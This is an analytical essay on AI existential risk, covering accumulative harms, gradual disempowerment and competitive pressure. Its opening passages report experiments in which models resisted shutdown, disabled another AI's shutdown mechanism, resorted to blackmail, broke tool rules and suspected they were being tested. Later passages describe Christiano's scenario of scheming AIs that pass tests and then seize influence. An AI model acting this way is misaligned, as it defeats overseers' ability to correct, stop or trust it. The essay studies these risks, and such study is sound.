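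Some evidence suggests that models' stated preferences can predict their other choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models chose the option they rated highest more than 60% of the time. But choosing a painting to save does not test patience. In PropensityBench, models acknowledged more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, then often used it. A model that waits for $1,200 in a questionnaire might therefore still cut corners when a task is due.

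### What the models may be doing

Palisade's finding about models that would never run again gives some support to the survival explanation. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, although they stressed that this did not show current models actively resisting such changes. Larger models in the study were also less favourable to outcomes that gave them coercive power, so a model that prefers to keep its values does not necessarily prefer to fight over them.

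Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on tests by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good interactions. The prompts did not emphasise the importance of completing a task. A shortage of time for Gemini itself does not explain the behaviour, because it was the other AI that faced shutdown. Loyalty copied from human writing might explain it, as might a more general aversion to shutdown.

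Fortune contrasts this with work by Google DeepMind, in which self-preserving sabotage fell to almost nothing when prompts did not emphasise the model's goal. The DeepMind researchers also said that businesses almost never emphasise goals in this way. The drop in sabotage supports the explanation that models defend themselves to complete their task, but it does not explain why they defend other models.

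Anthropic considered several hypotheses about why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail, and now mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in survival, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The success of training on better stories is evidence that stories influence the behaviour. It does not prove that bad stories caused it, because good examples might also counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else. Even if the behaviour were imitation, it would not be harmless, because a system that copied a fictional AI's panic could still send a real threat.

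A model's reasoning may also raise the possibility that it is in a test. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it did not comply immediately. When Gemini had been told to expect a shutdown message, there were far fewer such runs, but 89% of them included these doubts. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and the researchers checked a sample. They compare the situation to an escape room, where a voice warning you not to take the key might be part of the game.

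A model that suspects it is being tested could misbehave because it thinks it is supposed to defeat the shutdown script, or behave well because it thinks its developers are watching. This weakens the evidence from both high rates of resistance and scores of zero.

Pursuit of the assigned task explains more of current models' behaviour in the shutdown and pressure results than a general fear of running out of time does. It explains why Gemini was willing to stop after finishing its task, and why agents break rules even when nobody threatens them. Stories and the models' suspicion that they are being tested probably contribute too, and a weak survival motive remains possible. But pursuing a task can by itself make a model act hastily, even though it doesn't age, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

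To find out whether models respond to time itself, researchers would have to change the deadline while keeping the task, the consequences and the number of turns the same. They could also tell some models that they will run again after shutdown and others that they never will. Even then, short tests are better at detecting haste than patience, because a misaligned model that expected a better opportunity next year would shut down when told, as Gemini did under clear instructions.

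## Catastrophe from accumulated harms without an attack

The fourth step of the argument from agelessness is that an extinction-level catastrophe requires a quick confrontation. Kasirzadeh's 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* describes how AI could cause an existential catastrophe without one.

### Two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh states the decisive hypothesis in terms of superintelligence and "abrupt large-scale events" that drive humanity extinct or cause "an unrecoverable decline in its potential". Under the accumulative hypothesis, existential risks from AI result from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". Together, these disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb damage and recover, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

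In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system sets off the catastrophe. It reaches almost every part of society, and nothing can check its growth. The accumulative case involves many less powerful AI systems that each disturb some part of society, and these disturbances make one another worse. The accumulative hypothesis therefore rejects the confrontation in step 4 but not necessarily the speed, since the final collapse can still be fast.

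The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is older than Kasirzadeh's paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about people slowly losing influence to AI, quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described a "whimper" that erodes human potential or values over a long time. Kasirzadeh adds an account of how familiar social harms could combine. Other researchers have taken up her distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, lists mass unemployment and the concentration of power among accumulative risks.

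### How harms could combine

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a whole affect each other. The accumulation of harms starts with separate, local ones, such as a bug in one AI model or an error by a trading program.

Links between systems then spread the harm. If several companies have built products on the faulty model, all those products may fail. One AI's mistaken output can become another's input, so errors grow as they pass from system to system. A disturbance can also reinforce itself. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

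As such damage builds up, society becomes worse at correcting it, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the existing ones than to fade. Eventually the system reaches a threshold beyond which a small disturbance can change the whole system. That disturbance may come from outside AI. Failures then spread through the same connections that make a modern economy efficient.

### The perfect storm

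Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imaginary world in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms. The table shows what each harm contributes.

| Harm | What has happened by 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Personalised propaganda and fake recordings are everywhere | Agreement on basic facts |
| Insecurity | Criminals hijack household devices and combine them into networks that attack infrastructure | Power grids and communications |
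| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies monitor people much as authoritarian states do | Trust in governments |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and AI trading programs amplify each other's reactions | Incomes and financial markets |
| Rights infringement | Constant monitoring and unfair profiling lead people to censor themselves | Public debate and equality |

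The crisis begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, and the economic losses lead to protests and riots. Years of propaganda have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. In these unusual conditions, AI systems that used to make minor errors start making serious ones, and hospitals and communication networks fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

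The early links are believable because each harm weakens something that people would need in the blackout. The end is much less convincing. Kasirzadeh says recovery would be extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. Some of the supposedly smaller harms are also enormous, such as laboratories using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. The trigger is large too, and a storm or a failed software update would have tested the hypothesis better than a simultaneous attack on three continents.

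### Where an AI's motive matters

People supply most of the motives in this scenario. Criminals want money, governments want control, and companies want to spend less on wages. The AI systems mostly do what somebody deployed them to do.

The cyberattack is the exception, because Kasirzadeh does not say who ordered it. By then the networks of hijacked devices can act with some independence. If one of them attacked the grids to gain power, the scenario would contain a confrontation. But a criminal gang could cause the same blackout with the same consequences, so the scenario does not need an AI with that motive.

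The chain does not require a long-lived AI either. Even if developers retired every model after 14 months, the harms would continue to build up as long as companies replaced each model with another used in the same way.

A hostile AI could still take advantage of accumulating harms that it had done nothing to cause. Its chance of winning would rise as the people it had to defeat stopped trusting each other or became unable to keep their power stations running, which would give it a reason to wait.

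### A worked illustration

A small model shows how an ordinary shock can destroy a system that has survived many like it. The numbers are invented. Let D be the damage to a society's essential services, from 0 for none to 100 for complete failure. Let K be the most damage the society can still repair. Damage changes each month at the rate

dD/dt = −0.01 × D × (K − D)

The damage, D, shrinks when it is below the threshold K. Above K it grows, because the people making repairs depend on services that are failing. Accumulated harms lower K, so less damage is needed to start that growth.

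Now suppose that a shock of 20 points hits the society every year. The number of months it takes to bring the damage from a single shock down to 1 point is

(100/K) × ln[20(K − 1)/(K − 20)]

| Most damage it can repair, K | Time to repair one shock | Result if the shock comes every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 months | Recovers each time |
| 60 | 5.6 months | Recovers each time |
| 40 | 9.2 months | Recovers each time |
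| 30 | 13.5 months | Survives, with a little damage always left over |
| 25 | 18 months | Collapses at the third shock |
| 19 | Never | Collapses at the first shock |

In the fifth row, the society could survive any one of the shocks alone, but it collapses because about 4 points of damage remain when the second shock arrives and about 15 when the third does. An investigator who looked only at the third shock would find nothing unusual about it.

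Repair times nearly triple as K falls from 100 to 40, although the society still recovers from every shock. People who measured repair times could therefore treat the slowdown as a warning, but only if K fell gradually. A harm that cut K from 60 to 19 within a year would leave no time to notice the trend.

### Whether the harms add up, and whether people adapt

Kasirzadeh argues that when social harms interact, the size of each one is a poor guide to existential risk. Many people would call unemployment, propaganda and loss of privacy serious problems but not existential ones. She cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who distinguished his own fears from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm could contribute to an existential catastrophe, and she leaves open how to tell when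 one has become critical.

This answer shows that social harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but not that they are likely to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence, because support for one step does not necessarily support the next. If a chain has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. With ten independent chains like this, the chance that at least one would run to the end is about 27%. The improbability of a single scenario is therefore not enough to reject the hypothesis as a whole.

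Another objection is that societies adapt between shocks. Banks hold more cash after a crisis, and engineers reinforce a grid after a blackout. In the illustration, if K starts at 100 and accumulated harms lower it by 10 points a year, the society collapses after eight years. If people restore 6 of those 10 points each year, it collapses after twenty years, and if they restore all 10, it doesn't collapse.

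Kasirzadeh allows for some adaptation, since she draws the accumulative path as a zigzag with local recoveries. In her scenario, adaptation falls short because automation moves too fast for workers to retrain, AI systems take the new jobs as well, and some of the harms damage the institutions that would organise repairs. But she gives little weight to the possibility that AI would also raise K, perhaps by finding faults in a grid before they cause a blackout. She assumes in her scenario that the harms would outweigh the repairs, but that is an empirical question.

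### From collapse to extinction

Kasirzadeh herself raises the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weak evidence of irreversible collapse, because economies and supply chains kept working well enough to recover.

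A collapse can be an existential catastrophe even if people survive it. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as irreversible if humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, which need not resemble the present one. If the world fell back to farming villages and took a thousand years to industrialise again, people would suffer terribly, but the collapse would not be irreversible by this definition.

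Extinction is much harder to reach. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez estimates the chance that a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months.

| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
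|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the population falls to between 8,000 and 80,000. Survivors could live on stored food while they learned to produce their own, and between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to start again. But she also describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked local knowledge.

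Her most striking argument concerns the number of separate groups. Suppose 8 million survivors are divided into 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but Rodriguez does not believe that groups so large would be that likely to perish.

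This weakens Kasirzadeh's reply about interconnection. Connections help a collapse spread, but the collapse also breaks them, and people who no longer trade or travel are less exposed to each other's disasters. Something that threatened all the groups at once, such as an engineered disease, would link their fates again. If there were a 10% chance of a threat that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10% however many groups there were. A hostile AI that hunted down survivors would be a threat of this kind. So an AI's motive could greatly affect whether anyone survives, even though it makes little difference to whether society collapses.

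Survival does not guarantee a lasting recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which is not about AI, simulates repeated collapses over 1,000 years. Societies that used up resources quickly and recovered only a small part of what they had lost went through up to eight cycles, while those with slow depletion and strong recovery did not collapse. The simulation takes the extent of recovery as an input, so it can't show whether people would recover. Rodriguez also leaves out second catastrophes, centuries of stagnation and permanently terrible societies. Accumulated harms are therefore a much stronger objection to step 4 if that step concerns existential catastrophe in general than if it concerns only extinction.

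### If AI stops improving

The accumulative hypothesis also affects which precautions would work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if at least one premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
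- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the necessary research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years. They say humanity fails to survive if it is nearly wiped out or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices, and they leave aside exactly how the destruction would happen.

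The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the mechanism matters because a technical plateau would not remove accumulative risk. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies and governments could go on installing existing systems in banks, ministries and armies, and the connections between those systems could make society more fragile. Her commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), appeared with the journal version of the paper.

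Vredenburgh also doubts that an accident would lead to a ban in time. She compares the situation to a financial crisis in which banks held less and less cash over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not prompt stricter rules, and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. The warning shots that titotal expects from overconfident AIs might likewise never come if no AI was planning an attack. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring resilience directly, as central banks do with stress tests that estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might check whether a hospital could operate for a week without its AI systems.

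In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their long time frame already covers such cases. If fairly weak AI systems led to extinction over several centuries, those systems were powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there was never a technical plateau in their sense. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau much less reassuring, because people who saw AI progress stop could not tell whether they were safe or at the start of a slow decline.

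The two sides also disagree about whether AI could leave people alive but permanently miserable. Vredenburgh thinks competition for resources could do this, and that it would be as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AIs controlled humans, lasting misery would seem to require the AIs to intend it, because competition strong enough to reduce people to bare subsistence would probably push them below it. This argument applies to an AI competing with people, but it is weaker against accumulated harms, since many separate systems could keep people poor without any of them controlling humanity or intending the result.

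Vredenburgh adds that accumulative risk is hard to handle under the precautionary principle, which is roughly a rule against choosing a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. If regulators reject any project that adds more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, a hundred projects that each add an independent 0.1% risk would all pass, although together they create a risk of about 9.5%. The principle does not specify whether to judge the projects singly or together.

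Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but think an ideal regulator could solve it. Each year's development makes later development more likely and harder to reverse, so the regulator should count those future risks in today's decision. At some point the total risk would exceed the permitted level, even if nobody could say exactly when. This is a good answer in principle, but a regulator that cannot identify the limit will struggle to explain to a company why its project, rather than the previous one, has to stop.

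### Testing the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulated effects are too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that people should build monitoring systems to look for critical thresholds. But a realistic model can still fit any outcome. A calm decade could mean that society is resilient or that it is quietly becoming fragile, and a recovery could be genuine or a temporary rise within a longer decline.

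The hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance what would count against it. They might agree, for example, that it is less likely to be true if, as AI use becomes widespread, similar outages are repaired faster and failures in one industry spread less often to others. The opposite trends would support it, although ageing power lines or budget cuts could also cause them.

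*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why such evidence is hard to collect even for harms far less severe than existential ones. There may be no single event to investigate, and the effects of AI are hard to separate from other causes. For example, if a person becomes lonelier while using an AI assistant, the assistant could be causing the loneliness, or the person could be using it because they are lonely. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, for how long, and what to compare it with.

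Studies of social media support part of the mechanism. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. But they also cite a study of adolescents in which the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some and negative for others, and research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Because repeated use can change people without harming them, an observed change alone is not evidence of accumulating harm.

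Resilience may be easier to measure than the harms. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) builds on a framework that rates a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with AI risks and its capacity to adapt. The paper extends the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tries out its indicators on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show what a company says it does to prepare for failures, but not how quickly its customers would recover from one.

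Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations as the next step. They could show which connections between systems matter most, but their results would depend on assumptions about how fast harms arrive and how fast people repair the damage. Without measurements of both rates, a simulation could produce either a collapse or a recovery, as the eight-year and twenty-year cases above do.

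## Gradual loss of human influence to AI systems

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose their future because society breaks down. They could also lose it while society appears to work very well, with full shops and falling crime. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented this possibility in *Position*, a paper at a leading machine learning conference. The longer version, *Gradual Disempowerment*, explains how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI plotting against them, and why they might never regain it.

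### Why institutions have needed people

Governments and markets have always needed people, even though they often treat them badly. A dictator needs soldiers and tax collectors, and a factory needs workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is a large part of why institutions give people roughly what they want. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but these methods would lose much of their force if institutions no longer needed people. A strike, for example, would do little harm to an employer whose machines could do the work.

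Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have taken people's property, rights and lives, but argue that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on the people they were harming. AI could end that reliance because it might eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and left the rest to people.

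The argument requires AI that can replace people in most roles, but not a sudden jump in capability or an AI that wants power. If people stayed better at a large share of the work, institutions would still need them.

### The economy

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies grow and sell coffee because people with wages want to buy it. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and unless governments redistributed income, people's wishes would have less effect on what companies produced.

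Rising wages would not show that this danger had passed. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. People might also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take. Employers would then find fewer skilled applicants and have more reason to automate.

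Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become richer but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grows, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

A hypothetical case shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth, and AI systems control the other 1% for purposes of their own. People spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows at 5% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, so theirs grows at 10%. With continuous compounding, the ratio of human to AI wealth after t years is

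99 × e^(−0.05t)

If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, the results are as follows.

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth | Land people could buy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 99% | 100% |
| 50 | 12 times | 89% | 90% |
| 92 | 99 times | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 1,800 times | 5% | 5% |

For most of this period, people would probably think they were doing very well. They could buy extraordinary entertainment and medicine, while anything that needed a lot of land became harder to afford. But the example assumes that some wealth has no human owner from the start. If people owned and controlled all the wealth, the AI systems' faster growth would make people richer. A tax that removed the AI systems' extra five percentage points of growth would also keep the human share at 99%.

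### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs and habits as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves could preserve such an idea. They could also try out new conspiracy theories or addictive entertainments much faster than people could learn to resist them.

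An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a cultural pattern can spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

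People could keep a lively culture of their own and still have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments depend on people for taxes and enforcement. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can quietly ignore a cruel order. If AI systems earned most of the country's income and ran its police, a government could govern without the public's cooperation. Elections might continue, but AI systems would advise the politicians, draft the laws and carry them out. The laws could become so complicated that citizens needed an AI to tell them what they were allowed to do.

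Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of states that live on oil revenue and can therefore give less attention to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their example suggests that a government that does not need its citizens' labour may still pay for their comfort while giving them little say. But both countries have human rulers who live among the people they govern, so they are an imperfect guide to a state run largely by machines.

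### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence in one area would tend to spread to others, because institutions influence one another. Institutions can restrain each other, as when a government regulates a harmful company or newspapers expose a corrupt government. But a company can use the same connections to buy political support, as tobacco companies did for decades while also shaping public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profited from replacing workers with AI could likewise spend some of the profit on campaigns for weaker rules, which would let them replace more workers.

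Some remedies would restore people's income without securing their influence over the government. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody a generous income, people could again buy what they need, but they would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on taxes from their work. The proposed tax on AI use has this weakness. Its supporters want governments to pass it early, while they still have an incentive to look after citizens, but the tax would make governments more dependent on AI for revenue. It would protect people only if they kept enough political power to stop a later government from cutting the payments.

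### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an earlier account of how people could lose control without a surprise attack by one powerful AI. It describes what might happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. In the first half, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not at reaching those they can't measure.

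Police could halve the number of crimes reported in a city by preventing half the crimes or by discouraging half the victims who would have reported one. An AI that learns by trial and error to lower the number of reports will use whichever method is easier. Similarly, a company might learn to raise its profits by manipulating customers, and an investor's advisers might learn to make the investor feel influential.

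People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But Christiano expects correcting the measures to become too complicated for people, who would then hand that job to AI too. Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but they would really be getting richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. There might never be a moment when everybody agreed that people had lost control.

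In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Like Carlsmith's scheming AIs, they would behave well in training and in tests, so neither would reliably filter them out. They would be useful for years, with an occasional disaster, such as an automated company stealing its customers' money.

In Christiano's scenario, people eventually rely on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems might go wrong and disrupt others. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

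The first half is much better evidence than the second against the fourth step of the argument from agelessness, that an extinction-level catastrophe requires a quick confrontation. In the second half, AI systems turn on people, even if no single system plans the crisis. A commenter on the post adds that the machines would sooner or later need military force that people could not overcome, and that mild phrases about losing influence can hide this. But the systems would turn on people when people could no longer punish them, which does not require the systems to be short of time.

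### Competition as a source of haste

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes a scenario that depends even less on a hostile machine. He imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster, so their rivals have to adopt it or fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mainly with each other, until they can run without any human workers. Critch calls this network the "production web".

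For years the companies give people cheap goods and pay their former employees generous pensions. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and lawyers struggle to prove harm when customers are paying so little. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the companies' sites are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

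Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies. The ending is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever removes the next slow human step. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one dangerous company might not change the outcome if a competitor took its place.

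This process supplies the haste that the argument from agelessness says an AI would lack. Suppose a company can earn an extra $50 million by automating a year early, before it has finished its safety checks. Doing so adds one in a million to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected cost is

0.000001 × $100 trillion = $100 million

which is twice the company's gain, but nearly all of it falls on other people. The company's managers might want to finish the checks and still fear that a less careful rival would take their customers. None of this depends on how long anyone will live. Managers who never aged would face the same choice, and so would an AI that ran the company for them.

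Governments can face similar pressure from each other. In one of Critch's versions, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Kulveit and colleagues treat limits on AI ownership, taxes on AI profits and compulsory human oversight mostly as ways to gain time, because the more money a rule costs companies and countries, the more they will try to avoid it. They also want faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that can argue for people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

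Countries have sometimes overridden competitive pressure by banning profitable products and limiting working hours, and shareholders need oxygen too. Critch's story is most convincing where each company does a little damage that it can ignore, as with pollution. It is less convincing near the end, when the owners and their families are running out of air, unless they have already lost control of their companies.

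### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people need substantial resources to live well, and that if they permanently lost influence everywhere, they might eventually be unable to get even enough to survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar sequence, in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. It classifies this risk as unintentional.

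The last step in that chain is the weakest. Retired people have no jobs but still eat, because they have savings, pensions and relatives. If feeding and housing everyone takes a tenth of today's economy, at today's prices it would take one ten-thousandth of an economy a thousand times as large. So an overall shortage of resources would be unlikely to make people starve. They would starve if food became vastly more expensive, or if whoever controlled the resources refused to give up even that small share.

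In 2024, Critch put a 50% chance on people gradually handing control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die in the following decade from causes such as pollution, resource depletion and war. The 50% figure is his own judgement, and it is much higher than the flowchart or the production web story alone can support.

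People could also survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. They count this as an existential catastrophe only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Deciding whether people have lost their influence also involves a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and whose.

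Some people would not regard such a future as a catastrophe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI systems that truly served people could give them more of what they want. Patients already let surgeons make decisions they do not understand, but a patient can refuse the operation or find another surgeon. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can no longer withdraw it, even if the AI's decisions have been good so far.

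### Capital, votes and the need for misaligned AI

The same critic makes a strong case against the economic part of the argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI invest for them. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. This would leave a small number of people extremely rich and most others dependent on them, which would be a serious concentration of power but would not disempower humanity as a whole.

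Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so this defence makes people more dependent on the state just as the state stops needing them. He also doubted that ordinary investors could keep up during such rapid change. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Another reply supporting Kulveit noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, even with an AI to advise them.

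People may also keep legal ownership of something after they lose control of it. Kulveit gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Centuries ago, the king had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. Today it still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Human shareholders might similarly remain the legal owners of AI-run companies but have little control over them.

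A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to other kings. If AIs followed this pattern, they would have to overthrow some governments by force before the rest surrendered, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover. The history supports the commenter's account of how the change began, but Kulveit's example still shows that people can keep a title long after losing the power that came with it.

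Votes have a similar weakness, since they matter only if officials, courts and police carry out the result. They could also lose their value if AI shaped what voters wanted. The critic thinks people who owned most of the wealth would still decide which films, news and companions AI produced. Kulveit answers that culture helps determine what people want to buy, and that poor people can influence rich ones. As an example, he cites anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan for small payments, which he believes have influenced American politics.

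Another, more hopeful commenter suggested that if cheap AI can make almost perfectly engaging material, groups on the side of people might need only 1% of the world's content-making AIs to compete with the other 99%, and that audiences might prefer a message that favoured them. That seems plausible for entertainment, but it would help less if companies controlled which messages people saw.

The critic's main conclusion is that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. They guess that everybody losing power after researchers have solved technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also think moderate misalignment would not last, because millions of AI systems could spend years on alignment research, thinking over a hundred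 times as fast as people. If these systems were fairly well aligned, they would probably solve the problem. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for an AI that does what its developer wants and copes reasonably well when the developer's wishes conflict. He expects most powerful AIs to serve institutions rather than individuals. If a government's AI worked without fault and served the state as an institution, even the president might end up approving decisions that nobody had really made. If the same AI served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship.

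The second possibility is easier to believe than the first. A president who noticed that the AI was ignoring them would have a strong reason to change its instructions, so the critic is probably right that AI which reliably obeyed its users would leave at least some people in power. But whether those people kept control could matter very little for everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to think that most people could lose their own control without any machine disobeying an order.

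### Whether people would see it coming and resist

A slow process gives people time to respond, and aligned AI advisers could tell them what was happening. The critic thinks the few dozen people who control the leading companies and governments should be able to protect themselves, because their advisers would warn them that they were about to lose everything and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement.

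*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares such advisers to scientific reports on climate change, which have described the danger clearly for years without producing enough action. The comparison is fair for ordinary voters and politicians but less so for a president or a chief executive, because climate change mostly harms other people and later generations, whereas these leaders would be losing their own power.

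The critic then tries to make the opposing case and finds it stronger than expected. In this scenario, about twenty companies sell advanced AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them, so companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings. People who profit from handing resources to AI come to believe that AI deserves them, and they take any warning as an attack on their character. To stay competitive, people have to use AI systems that put over 99% of the resources towards the systems' own goals. The critic still thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely, partly because they expect people to live much longer, and big changes in culture often happen when an older generation dies.

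Waiting for clear evidence would be risky even with good advisers, because by the time people had the strongest reason to resist, they would have lost most of their means of doing so. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to do it, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the decision. Yampolskiy's patient AI creates this kind of dependence on purpose, but companies could create it just by cutting costs.

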